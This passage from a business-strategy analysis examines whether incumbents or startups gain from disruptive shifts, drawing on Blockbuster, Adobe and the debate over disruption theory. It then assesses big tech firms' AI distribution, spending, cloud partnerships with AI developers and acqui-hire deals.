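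But a store's rent stays the same when a customer leaves. Before rent, wages and other overheads, Blockbuster earned a gross profit of $3.6 billion in 2004, about 17% of it from late fees. By this measure, dropping late fees would have been worthwhile once about 2% of customers were leaving each year, provided that it kept those customers. The true threshold is between the two estimates, because Blockbuster could close stores, but only slowly. Managers who looked at operating profit would have thought dropping the fees ruinous and underestimated how much each lost customer cost.

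Tests had convinced Blockbuster's executives that extra business would make up for the lost late fees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blockbuster to Halt Late Fees, but There’s a Catch*. In 2005 it made up for only part of them. Late-fee revenue fell by $532 million, while other rental revenue rose by $309 million, nearly half of it from the online service. Blockbuster was also paying to build that service, and the rental market was shrinking. Excluding write-downs, its operating profit of $251 million became a loss of about $70 million.

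Blockbuster had little money to cover such a loss. When it separated from its parent company, Viacom, in 2004, it had borrowed heavily to pay its shareholders about $906 million. S&P Global Ratings cut the company's credit rating in April 2005, citing the income lost from late fees in *Blockbuster Inc. Ratings Lowered; Outlook Negative* (2005). *Blockbuster Blunders Its Q2* (2005) reports that by August Blockbuster needed its lenders to waive loan conditions it would otherwise have broken. It ended the year with about 1.2 million online subscribers, compared with roughly 4.2 million for Netflix, and went bankrupt in 2010.

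Helmer suspects that Blockbuster would have finished Netflix if it had responded a year sooner. That cannot be tested, but Blockbuster would have been more profitable then and would not yet have taken on the debt.

### Adobe's move to subscriptions

Adobe, which makes Photoshop, used to sell its programs for a single payment, which in 2012 was about $2,600 for the complete collection. That year it began offering the programs for about $50 a month, and in 2013 it announced that only subscribers would get new versions. A customer who would have paid $2,600 at once now paid about $600 in the first year. Adobe's revenue fell from about $4.4 billion in 2012 to $4.1 billion in 2013, and its net profit fell by about two-thirds. By 2015 revenue had reached $4.8 billion.

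Much of this loss was delayed payment. At those prices, a subscriber who stayed for a little over four years would pay as much as someone who bought the collection once, and would then keep paying. Blockbuster could not expect to recover its lost late-fee revenue this way. Adobe also had healthy finances, and no newcomer was taking its customers at the time. Professional users who disliked the new terms had few good alternatives.

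Adobe's change caused less internal conflict than IBM's or Microsoft's because its old and new businesses sold the same programs. It had no separate division whose success would harm an older one. Its example is encouraging for incumbents that only have to change how they charge, but much less so for those whose new product competes with the old one.

### How much of the delay cannibalization explains

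In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) tried to measure how much of incumbents' usual delay comes from protecting old sales, which individual cases can't show. The study is of hard disk drives, the industry Christensen used to develop the theory of disruption. It covers manufacturers from 1981 to 1998, using data that Igami (2011) assembled from industry publications.

Incumbents adopted new kinds of disk drive later than entrants did. Three forces could affect this gap: cannibalization, the incentive to move before competitors do, and any difference in innovation costs between the two groups. These forces act at the same time, so comparing adoption dates alone can't separate their effects.

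Igami built a model in which each firm chooses when to adopt the new technology, based partly on what it expects its competitors to do. Igami then estimated the costs that would make the firms' actual choices sensible. Researchers can use such a model to calculate how the industry would have behaved without one of the forces, for example if incumbents had ignored the effect on their old products.

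The incumbents had strong reasons to move first and a substantial cost advantage over entrants, but they still moved later. In a 2013 draft, Igami found that cannibalization explains at least 51% of the gap in timing. The paper was later published in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Igami 2017).

The estimate depends on the assumption that firms looked ahead and chose the most profitable option. If the delay came from managers' mistakes or fights between divisions, a model like this can misattribute it. Even so, the result is evidence that the replacement effect mattered substantially in the same industry that Christensen explained mainly by how firms listen to their customers.

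Igami's findings are compatible with what Bresnahan and colleagues found at IBM. Igami measured when firms adopted a new technology, but IBM's problems came after it had started early enough to set the standard for PCs.

### The dispute over disruption theory

In an MIT Sloan Management Review article, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh divided Christensen's theory into four elements. They took 77 examples of disruption from two of Christensen's books, the second written with Michael Raynor, and asked at least one expert on each industry what had happened. To avoid leading the experts, they did not mention disruption until the end of each interview.

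Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) lists how many of the 77 cases had each of the theory's four elements. Incumbents had been steadily improving their products in 53 cases, their products had gone beyond what customers needed in 17, they had been capable of responding in 47, and they floundered in 48. Only seven cases, or 9%, had all four. These included Amazon, the accounting program QuickBooks and Salesforce, which rented out software over the internet while its older competitors sold programs for customers to install.

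King and Baatartogtokh found other explanations for many of the remaining cases. In at least 40% of the 77 cases, changed conditions had made large scale more valuable, so the market had room for fewer firms. The bookshop chain Borders, for example, had such high fixed costs that it could not survive once Amazon took some of its customers. In at least 30% of cases, so many newcomers tried different business models that some were likely to find a better one than the incumbents had. Other incumbents carried heavy costs from the past, such as the pensions that American steel companies had promised their workers.

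They also point to failed predictions. Christensen and a co-author had warned makers of 2.5-inch disk drives that ignoring 1.8-inch drives was dangerous. When an executive at one manufacturer disagreed, Christensen and his co-author replied that this was exactly the mistake they were warning about. The executive was right, and manufacturers later stopped making 1.8-inch drives.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Debating Disruptive Innovation* introduces several replies to King and Baatartogtokh's criticism, including ones by Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere, a business professor, and Martin Bienenstock, a lawyer, who both dispute its conclusions. Christensen had answered earlier statistical studies by arguing that their measures were too blunt and that careful case studies supported the theory. That defence works less well against King and Baatartogtokh, who studied Christensen's own cases.

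Christensen, Raynor and McDonald make a better argument in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, that success is not part of the definition, so a disrupter may fail. If so, the 29 cases in which incumbents did not flounder count against any claim that disruption usually brings incumbents down, but not against the definition. Digitopoly also urges caution about King and Baatartogtokh's result, because they read the theory very literally.

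Random mistakes by the experts can't explain such a low score. If all 77 cases had all four elements, and each expert judgment had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 50 cases would still have passed. It is more plausible that the experts consistently misunderstood what they were asked, especially about whether products exceeded customers' needs. One medical expert, asked whether surgery had exceeded those needs before less invasive methods arrived, wondered whether this would mean "too little risk of death".

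Defenders could drop that element and keep the others, but the theory would be much less useful for prediction. In Christensen's account, customers accept a worse product because the old one is better than they need. Without this condition, the theory is only that capable firms sometimes respond badly, which gives little help in predicting when they will.

In a later article, *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, King and Baatartogtokh also reject Christensen's advice that incumbents should set up a semi-independent unit to fight an unfamiliar technology. They call it unreliable because it ignores differences in capability and the costs and benefits of winning. IBM and Microsoft both had the necessary skills, and their separate units worked well at first. Problems arose when the units grew large enough to affect the parent company's main business.

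### Which conditions AI shares

The table compares the six contests. The times start when the new approach became a threat, or at the newcomer's launch where that date is clearer.

| Incumbent and shift | Main thing at risk from copying | Time to respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, personal computers | Reputation for reliability | About two years | Set the standard, then lost control of it |
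| Microsoft, browsers | Programmers' dependence on Windows | Under a year for a first version | Won browsers but missed most internet businesses |
| Microsoft, phones | Licence fees | Over five years to drop them | Lost, then grew in cloud computing |
| Compaq, direct sales | Dealers' goodwill | Over ten years from Dell's founding | Lost the lead to Dell |
| Blockbuster, online rental | At least half of operating profit | About five years | Went bankrupt |
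| Adobe, subscriptions | Revenue for a few years | Chose its own time | Grew |

Six famous cases can't establish a general rule, but they count against some simple ones. IBM responded quickly to the PC and still lost its position in that market. It didn't have to give up much profit to enter, while Adobe gave up a lot in its own shift and did well. Three other conditions fit the outcomes better: whether the new business damaged something the old one needed, who controlled the route to customers, and whether the incumbent could afford the change.

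AI can create the same conflict over reputation that IBM faced. Models still make mistakes, and a company known for accurate tax or medical software has more to lose from releasing an unreliable assistant than an unknown startup does. The incumbent may reasonably add more checks and release its product later, as IBM did with PCs after 1985. The delay matters less where customers want those checks enough to wait.

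Control of distribution helps today's incumbents, as it helped Microsoft with its browser. Firms that own operating systems or office software can put an AI assistant in front of people who never looked for one. But the advantage has limits. It brought users to Microsoft's browser but did not give the company a successful search business, and Microsoft's distribution methods led to a lawsuit.

The largest technology firms are far richer than Blockbuster was in 2005, so they can survive several years of lower profit. A smaller software company with heavy debts may not be able to, even if its managers know exactly what to do. Adobe's easy path is also harder to follow in AI, because every answer uses computing power. An incumbent that replaces a cheap-to-run product with an AI one may never recover part of the lost margin.

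Businesses can often switch to another developer's AI model with modest changes to their own programs, much as PC buyers could switch from IBM to Compaq and keep their software. This weakens the position of any leading developer, including a startup that has just overtaken an incumbent.

Christensen's condition that products exceed customers' needs is harder to find. Office programs may have more features than most people use, but few people would say that a search engine answers their questions better than they need. The large number of newcomers more closely resembles the past. Even if each incumbent chooses as wisely as any startup, hundreds of startups can try more business models than a few large firms, so a startup will probably find some of the best ones first.

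## Why might the largest platforms gain most from AI?

A startup that finds a better way to sell AI still needs users, computing power and money. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft already have all three, and they may profit even from AI products they didn't invent.

### Reaching users and winning contracts

When Microsoft adds an AI assistant to its office programs, it reaches people who already have those programs open. It still pays for the computing behind each answer but spends almost nothing on finding users.

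Suppose an AI assistant earns $10 a month from each user and costs $6 a month per user to run. A startup that spends $60 on advertising to win a user needs fifteen months to get its money back, so it loses money if the average user leaves after a year. Microsoft could sell the same product to its existing customers without that advertising, and would profit from the first month.

Established firms have a similar advantage with business customers. A bank that wants to use AI on its clients' records has to check the supplier's security and agree on who may see the data. If it buys the AI from its existing cloud provider, it has already done much of that work. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, says that companies would rather use AI close to their data than move the data elsewhere. Amazon (2026) reports that Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock,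 its service for accessing AI models, as they had a year earlier.

The cloud providers also have very large contracts for future work. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, for the quarter to September 2026, list $677 billion of business that customers have signed for but Microsoft has not yet delivered, 73% more than a year earlier. AI developers such as Anthropic sign some of the largest contracts, so these contracts are weaker evidence than they look that ordinary companies trust the cloud providers.

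Good distribution doesn't guarantee that people will like the product. In June 2025 Thompson judged that Microsoft's Bing search engine had gained little ground by adding AI. He saw little evidence that Alexa+, Amazon's new voice assistant, was available. Microsoft published few usage figures for most of its Copilot assistants, which he took as a bad sign. GitHub Copilot, its tool for programmers, had an early start and Microsoft's backing, but startups such as Cursor had overtaken it.

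Copilot has done better since then. Microsoft merged several of its tools into one, and daily users rose by almost half in one quarter and more than fivefold in a year, according to the journalist 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*. A fivefold rise could still leave Copilot with a small share of Microsoft's customers. But Microsoft already had its huge customer base in 2025, so a better product probably explains more of the growth than distribution does. Distribution gave Microsoft time to improve Copilot, whereas a startup whose first assistant had disappointed people for two years might not have survived to release a better one.

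### Private data

Thompson suggested in 2025 that data might be Google's most important advantage. Its video generator, Veo, can draw on YouTube. Google has also scanned books and archived research papers for years, and websites can't block its web crawler without risking disappearance from search results. Apple has access to personal information on its customers' phones, which could help an assistant understand what they want.

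Meta uses data on what people do, but after Apple began letting iPhone users stop apps from tracking them, Meta could no longer see directly which advertisements led to sales. In January 2023 Stratechery argued that Meta could use AI to estimate this, and that hardly any competitor could afford the equipment. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Meta showed 10% more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. Advertisers pay more for advertisements that work, so the higher price fits Stratechery's argument, although a general rise in demand for advertising would also raise prices.

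The evidence that private data produces better general-purpose models is weaker. In 2025 Thompson rated the data of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft as "good", but he rated Amazon's models "poor" and Meta's "OK", and listed Microsoft as having no models of its own. He thought people used Google's Gemini much less than the models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies with no search engine or video site to draw data from. Private data seems to be most useful for improving the product that generates it, as with Meta's advertising.

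Even that advantage can shrink. Google learns which links are useful when people click on search results, but it learns much less when someone reads a chatbot's answer and leaves. Thompson listed this loss of feedback as a risk to the company.

### Computing capacity and cash

A firm that designs its own AI chips can avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin. Google has done this for years, and in 2025 Thompson considered its computing infrastructure the best in the world and Gemini the most attractively priced of the leading models. Amazon's customers saved more than $2 billion in one quarter by using its chips, according to journalist 鲍's (2026) account of the company's earnings call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Amazon plans to offer its Trainium AI chip outside its own cloud by the end of 2027. However, a firm using its own chips may miss out on tools and improvements that others develop for Nvidia's.

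Owning computing capacity matters most when it is scarce. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft can choose how much of its capacity to use for Copilot and how much to rent out. A startup that rents capacity can't make that choice, which is why Anthropic warned its investors that its suppliers might meet their own needs first.

Few startups could afford to build on the same scale. The table shows capital spending by four of the five firms, most of it on data centres and the equipment inside them. Alphabet is Google's parent company.

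| Firm | July to September 2026 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $200 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | At least $135 billion |

*Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's total also covers robots and satellites, and that the company spent only $128 billion in 2025. Together the four firms spent about $207 billion in three months, more than twelve times Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year.

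### Cloud sales whichever developer wins

Amazon's Bedrock sells OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Anthropic's Claude, SpaceXAI's Grok, and models from the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight frontier models of similar quality to coexist within two or three years, with most companies using several. That outcome would suit Amazon, which would have less to sell if one developer dominated and built its own data centres.

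Cars and petrol are what economists call complements. People use them together, so when one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises. AI models and rented computing power are also complements, so if competition drives down the price of models, customers should use more of both. Thompson has argued that if Chinese firms turned chips and models into cheap commodities, the large American technology firms would benefit most and Nvidia would suffer.

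Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), also charges mainly for use, while many software companies charge for each employee with an account. If an AI startup takes customers from one of those companies, the startup will probably need more computing power than that company did, and AWS can sell it that power.

The best evidence for the view that incumbents gain most from AI is their cloud results for the quarter to September 2026. AWS revenue grew by 39% to $46 billion, its fastest growth in nearly five years. Microsoft's Azure revenue grew by 48% to $33.2 billion, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Google Cloud revenue grew by 103% to $30.7 billion, and its operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

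Some of this revenue comes from AI developers spending their investors' money, and it would shrink if those investors stopped funding them. The largest developers are also looking for alternatives, and Anthropic has leased its own data centres.

### Thompson's verdicts on the five firms

In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Thompson assessed whether AI would help or threaten the main business of each of the five firms. He repeated the exercise in June 2025.

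| Firm | January 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Helped by small models that run on its devices | Sustaining, despite poor AI products |
| Google | AI may be disruptive to search | Still disruptive to search, but Google has responded well |
| Meta | A huge opportunity in advertising and recommendations | Sustaining, with larger risks than he had thought |
| Microsoft | The best placed of all | Sustaining for Azure, possibly disruptive for office software |
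| Amazon | Depends on demand for rented chips and their price | Much better placed than he had thought |

Thompson became more confident about Amazon partly because of Anthropic. He thought conflict between OpenAI and Microsoft was inevitable because both wanted to own the customer relationship. Anthropic had no strong consumer product and could work more easily with Amazon as a supplier. AWS has since grown faster, as he expected.

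Thompson's view of Microsoft became less favourable as the company's relationship with OpenAI worsened. At the time, Azure was the only outside cloud that could sell access to OpenAI's models, and Thompson urged Microsoft to secure this exclusivity permanently, even if it had to give up much of its claim on OpenAI's business. Amazon now sells those models too, yet Azure's growth rose from 43% to 48% in the latest quarter. Exclusive access to the leading model seems to have mattered less to Azure's growth than having computers to rent.

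Thompson worried that AI might replace some of the workers who use Microsoft's office software. In the latest quarter, revenue from the business version of Microsoft 365 rose by 17%, but growth in the number of paying users slowed from 7% to 5%. Microsoft is therefore earning roughly 11% more from each user. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) describes how the company is also adding charges based on how much customers use Copilot. These charges would protect it if the number of users began to fall.

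Meta's results are harder to interpret. Meta (2026) reports that revenue rose by 26% but costs rose by 68%, which cut its operating margin from 40% to 20%. AI accounts for only part of the increase in costs, because Meta also had to pay billions of dollars in legal settlements (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). In 2025 Thompson took Mark Zuckerberg's hurried and extremely expensive hiring of AI researchers as a sign that chatbots threatened Meta more than he had realised. People who talk to a chatbot have less time for Facebook and Instagram, where Meta shows its advertisements. By August 2026 *AI*, an index of Thompson's articles, described Meta's earnings as "a bit disappointing" and its promises about AI products as "more disconcerting".

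Google's main business, search, has kept growing. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that search revenue rose by 12% in the latest quarter, after rises of 19% and 17% in the previous two. But the cloud business accounted for about three-fifths of the increase in Alphabet's revenue and four-fifths of the increase in its operating profit. In 2025, Thompson called the cloud much more promising for Google than search because the company had no existing cloud profits to protect.

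Apple took a different course. Its AI models were well behind the leaders in 2025, and Thompson advised it either to deepen its partnership with OpenAI or to spend billions of dollars to buy a developer such as France's Mistral. Instead, Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Apple's next generation of models, including those behind a new version of Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini. In July Apple sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets.

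This deal illustrates the power of distribution. Although Apple had fallen behind in AI, it could still choose among suppliers because the winner would reach iPhone owners. It also avoided much of the cost of developing a leading model. The risk is that Apple now depends on the company behind Android, the iPhone's main competitor. But if Jassy is right about the number of comparable models, Apple should be able to find another supplier.

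Apple's weak AI products have not visibly hurt its sales so far. Apple (2026) reports record revenue of $479 billion for the year to September, and iPhone revenue rose by 17.5% in the final quarter (Voorhees, 2026, *Apple Reports Q4 2026 Revenue of $114.5 Billion*). People can use ChatGPT and Claude on iPhones, so better AI gives them no immediate reason to buy a different phone. Thompson worries about the longer term. Most people once used the internet on Windows PCs, but the internet also helped to create the smartphone, where Microsoft failed. OpenAI has hired Jony Ive, Apple's former chief designer, to work on its own devices.

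### Does a successful response make an innovation sustaining?

Thompson's 2023 article opens by classifying past innovations as sustaining if incumbents grew stronger afterwards and disruptive if startups captured most of the value. By this reasoning, AI counts as a sustaining innovation for any incumbent that manages to respond to it.

Thompson found that history didn't quite fit this pattern. Apple and Google were already established companies when they came to dominate smartphones, which disrupted Microsoft. Amazon, Microsoft and Google built most of the infrastructure for cloud computing, which displaced older server makers. He concluded that disruptive products come from firms new to a market, but that those firms are often large and successful elsewhere. This strengthens the case that today's largest platforms might gain most from AI, since each can compete in the others' markets with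 far more money than a startup has.

A more basic problem with the original test is that nobody can apply it until they know the outcome. AI counts as sustaining if Google prospers and disruptive if Google fails, so the label can't help anyone predict which will happen.

Incumbents can also respond to a new technology and still fail. IBM built a personal computer, Blockbuster dropped its late fees and Kasper sold the first proximity aligner, but all three lost their lead. An incumbent can copy a product quickly and still earn far less from it than from the old one. Google's ability to put AI answers at the top of its search results only shows that it has the technology. AI would be sustaining for search only if Google earned at least as much from those searches as before.

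A company's overall profit can also hide the disruption of one of its businesses. The smartphone was not a sustaining innovation for Windows, even though Microsoft later succeeded in cloud computing. Similarly, Google Cloud's revenue could keep doubling while AI assistants replaced search.

Thompson's articles also contain a better test, which is whether the new product suits the way the incumbent already earns money. He called Microsoft's move from selling programs to renting them over the internet sustaining because Microsoft already charged by subscription. An analyst can apply this test in advance by estimating whether a customer who adopts the new product will pay the incumbent more or less. An Azure customer who starts using AI pays Microsoft more. A company that needs fewer office workers because of AI may pay Microsoft less for Microsoft 365, unless the new charges for using Copilot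 make up the difference.

### Will the spending pay for itself?

The largest platforms no longer pay for all of their expansion out of their own earnings. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in the year to September 2026, but its purchases of property and equipment exceeded that by $42.4 billion. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, and its spending exceeded its cash income by $9.1 billion in the following quarter. Alphabet also has commitments worth $1.08 trillion, some of which run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

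The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to another, and that nobody knows how much of the investment will turn into earnings. According to the Bank's estimates, reported in Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the biggest cloud and data-centre companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. The Bank puts their debts and other commitments, many of which don't appear on their balance sheets, at more than $4 trillion.

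As a rough calculation, suppose Alphabet's $200 billion of spending in 2026 buys equipment that lasts five years, and that Alphabet wants a return of 10% a year. The equipment must then bring in about $53 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. If better chips make it obsolete after three years, it must bring in about $80 billion a year. Including buildings, which last much longer than chips, would lower both figures, but Microsoft says about three-quarters of its own spending goes on short-lived equipment.

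Google Cloud's operating profit is running at about $44 billion a year, after deducting the cost of older equipment. Some of the new capacity will also serve search and YouTube, so Alphabet could plausibly reach the required return if Google Cloud keeps growing quickly. But Alphabet expects to spend another $300 billion in 2027, which would have to bring in a further $79 billion a year on the same five-year assumption.

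Heavy spending may be sensible even if the return is poor, because a firm that doesn't spend could lose even more. Thompson thinks Meta is in this position. If AI becomes an ordinary component that anyone can buy, Meta could have avoided most of its AI spending. But if one developer builds something far more capable and won't share it, Meta could be displaced, as MySpace was by Facebook. If several firms reason this way, they may all spend heavily just to keep their existing customers. Much of the benefit would then go to Nvidia and AI users, while the platforms would earn a lower return on their investment than they do now.

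If investors became less willing to finance AI, the largest platforms would probably cope better than the startups. Amazon could again cover its spending from its own cash by cutting purchases of property and equipment by about a fifth. A model developer that depends on new investment to pay for its computing would have a much harder time, and the platforms might then be able to buy its business cheaply.

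## How do large firms fund, buy or shut out potential rivals?

An incumbent that doubts it can match a newcomer may do better to buy a stake in it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, own stakes in AI developers that compete with them. *Coopting Disruption*, by the law professors Lemley and Wansley, argues that such deals help explain why nobody has overtaken the largest technology firms for twenty years. A more favourable view is that the same deals funded the strongest challengers those firms have faced.

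### The cooption argument

Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft each grew by displacing an earlier leader. When Lemley and Wansley wrote in early 2024, no newcomer had displaced any of them. The usual explanations for their lasting dominance are that their products gain value as more people use them, that they favour their own services, and that they copy competitors' features. Lemley and Wansley accept these explanations but find them insufficient, because Microsoft had similar advantages in the 1990s and still lost the browser market to newcomers after beating Netscape.

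In their view, executives have now learned from Christensen that a large firm will probably struggle to build a disruptive product itself, so they try to manage the startups that might.

Large firms begin by watching startups and investing in them. Founders usually pitch to investors without a confidentiality agreement. An investor who sits on a startup's board, or attends its meetings, sees the startup's finances and plans and can nudge it towards products that suit the investor. Independent venture capitalists also have reason to cooperate with large firms, because most of their profit comes from a few very large sales and few companies can afford to buy at those prices.

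Large firms can then ration what startups need. According to internal documents that leaked during a lawsuit, Facebook gave user data to Amazon, which advertised on Facebook, but cut off the messaging startup MessageMe once it had grown large. Incumbents can also ask for regulation, because they can bear the cost more easily than startups can. Lemley and Wansley's examples of rules protecting an incumbent include the Hush-a-Phone, a rubber attachment that made a telephone handset quieter. AT&T and its regulators blocked it because they feared it could damage the network.

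If a startup is still a threat, the incumbent buys it. Lemley and Wansley point out that the largest firms pay a lot for startups even though they could copy many of the products. Sometimes they want the engineers, but otherwise the price suggests that they fear what the startup would become on its own. Mark Zuckerberg argued for buying startups such as Instagram because "they could be very disruptive to us".

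Lemley and Wansley admit that funding a startup, refusing to deal with it and buying it all make sense even for a firm that doesn't want to suppress anyone. This makes their theory of cooption hard to test, because almost any conduct toward a startup would fit it.

Lemley and Wansley call AI the clearest case. Google bought DeepMind for $650 million in 2014 after promising its founders an independent board to oversee the technology, but the board met only once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, a chatbot startup, began as independent companies but all took money from the largest firms. Lemley and Wansley feared that these investors would steer AI towards protecting their existing businesses, and asked whether Google would keep paying for DeepMind's research on the shapes of proteins. Google released AlphaFold 3, a new version of DeepMind's system for predicting those shapes, in May 2024.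 The release counts against their prediction, though one project can't settle the matter.

### What the cloud partnerships contain

Contracts between large technology firms and AI developers are better evidence of how these firms treat potential rivals than the general pattern is. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide documents about their partnerships. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes the terms, though the agency blacked out many details. It does not cover whether any of the terms broke the law.

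By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. In return, the investors received shares or a claim on profits, as well as part of the developers' sales revenue. The developers promised to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. Anthropic reportedly committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested in it.

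Suppose a cloud provider invests $4 billion in a developer, which spends it all on computing that costs the provider $2.4 billion to supply. The provider gets a $4 billion stake for $2.4 billion, but only if the machines would otherwise have stood idle. If other customers want the same capacity at the same price, the provider gives up $4 billion of sales to them, and the stake costs the full amount. According to its documents, one provider was also protected if the developer ran out of money, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself.

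Some contracts restricted which cloud providers a developer could use and how it could release its models. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. At least one developer could not release a model through its own service before its partner's cloud had it, or keep a substantially better version for its own customers. Moving to another cloud is slow even when a contract allows it. Changes in OpenAI's public code suggest that the company was still moving its work to Azure 17 months after its 2019 deal with Microsoft.

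The information that cloud providers get from their AI partners best supports Lemley and Wansley's argument, because all three providers also build AI models. One provider saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue. Another described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. At least one planned to train its models on its partner's output. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue without it.

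The developers also received engineering help, a say in the design of new chips, access to the clouds' business customers, and some discounts well above the advertised ones. Developers without such a partner had a harder time. In 2023 one provider wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed computing for short periods. That could reflect favouritism or a shortage of chips. To tell which, the FTC would have had to compare the partnered developers' discounts with those that other large customers negotiated privately, which its study did not cover.

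### Microsoft loosens its hold on OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion after Elon Musk's departure had left the company short of money. Lemley and Wansley judged in 2024 that Microsoft had "essentially locked up control" of OpenAI. An agreement announced in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and an amendment in April 2026 have since changed Microsoft's position considerably.

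| Term | 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing supplier | Azure only | Any supplier, plus $250 billion of new Azure purchases | Any supplier, with Azure as the main one |
| Where OpenAI may sell | Azure only | Access for programmers on Azure, most other products on any cloud | Every product on any cloud, normally on Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence to the technology | Exclusive | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |

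*Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) notes that OpenAI had already made cloud deals with Amazon and Google before the April amendment. The amendment partly brought the contract into line with what OpenAI was already doing.

Microsoft gave up much of its control over where OpenAI does business but kept a large share of the proceeds. In October 2025 its stake of about 27% was worth roughly $135 billion, about ten times what it had invested. OpenAI must also pay Microsoft part of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than Xbox.

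### Anthropic's backers have few votes

Amazon's investment in Anthropic had reached $18 billion by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google may buy up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic goes public. Neither firm gets much formal control. Anthropic's business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust will elect most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

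The backers' influence comes from supply, sales and credit. Anthropic must pay its three cloud providers at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. That is about six years of revenue at its second-quarter 2026 rate. Sales through the same providers' marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

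Financing contracts can also give large firms influence over AI developers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, which the published contract does not disclose. A backer that can withhold money when growth disappoints has a say in the company's plans even without voting rights. But revenue targets push a developer to sell more, so they are a poor way to suppress a rival. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of rent as interest-bearing debt instead of cash.

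### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

A partnership leaves the startup in business. A large firm can instead pay to license a startup's technology and hire its founders and much of its staff. The startup can use the licence fee to repay its investors, and it continues as a smaller company. Because the large firm buys no shares, it may not have to notify competition authorities as it would before a merger.

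Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection in March 2024, Amazon with Adept in June and Google with Character.AI in August. The heads of all three startups took senior jobs at the larger firms, according to the FTC report. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in the Character.AI deal, which brought back Noam Shazeer, who had called Google too cautious about AI. He became one of three people leading work on Gemini.

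A large firm can take over much of a startup without buying the company. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 and raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. In 2024 Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence, and hired Suleyman and most of the staff. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that September that the deal counted as a merger, because a team and its know-how can amount to a business. It allowed the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

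Inflection then turned to selling AI to businesses. Suleyman became head of Microsoft AI, which in 2025 released a large language model it had trained itself. The October 2025 agreement also freed Microsoft to develop the most advanced AI without OpenAI, and in March 2026 Microsoft moved Suleyman from running Copilot to building models. The Inflection deal removed an independent developer, but it also helped Microsoft rely less on OpenAI.

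### Would the proposed remedies reach these deals?

Lemley and Wansley want to change the law in four areas.

- **Boards.** Since 1914 American law has stopped competing companies from sharing directors, with exceptions where they compete for only small sales. The ban would extend to startups that have not yet entered the market, and to any manager or board observer whom an incumbent sends.
- **Access.** A monopolist that sells data or network access to some companies would have to offer comparable terms to others, unless they compete in the market the data came from. Privacy and security would remain valid reasons to refuse, and only governments could sue.
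- **Regulation.** Lawmakers would be suspicious when incumbents ask for rules, avoid limits on who may enter a market, and exempt small firms from some costs for a time.
- **Acquisitions.** The authorities would presume against any purchase by the five largest firms of a startup working on a listed technology, such as generative AI. The buyer could answer by proving that the startup would otherwise fail and that nobody else could buy it.

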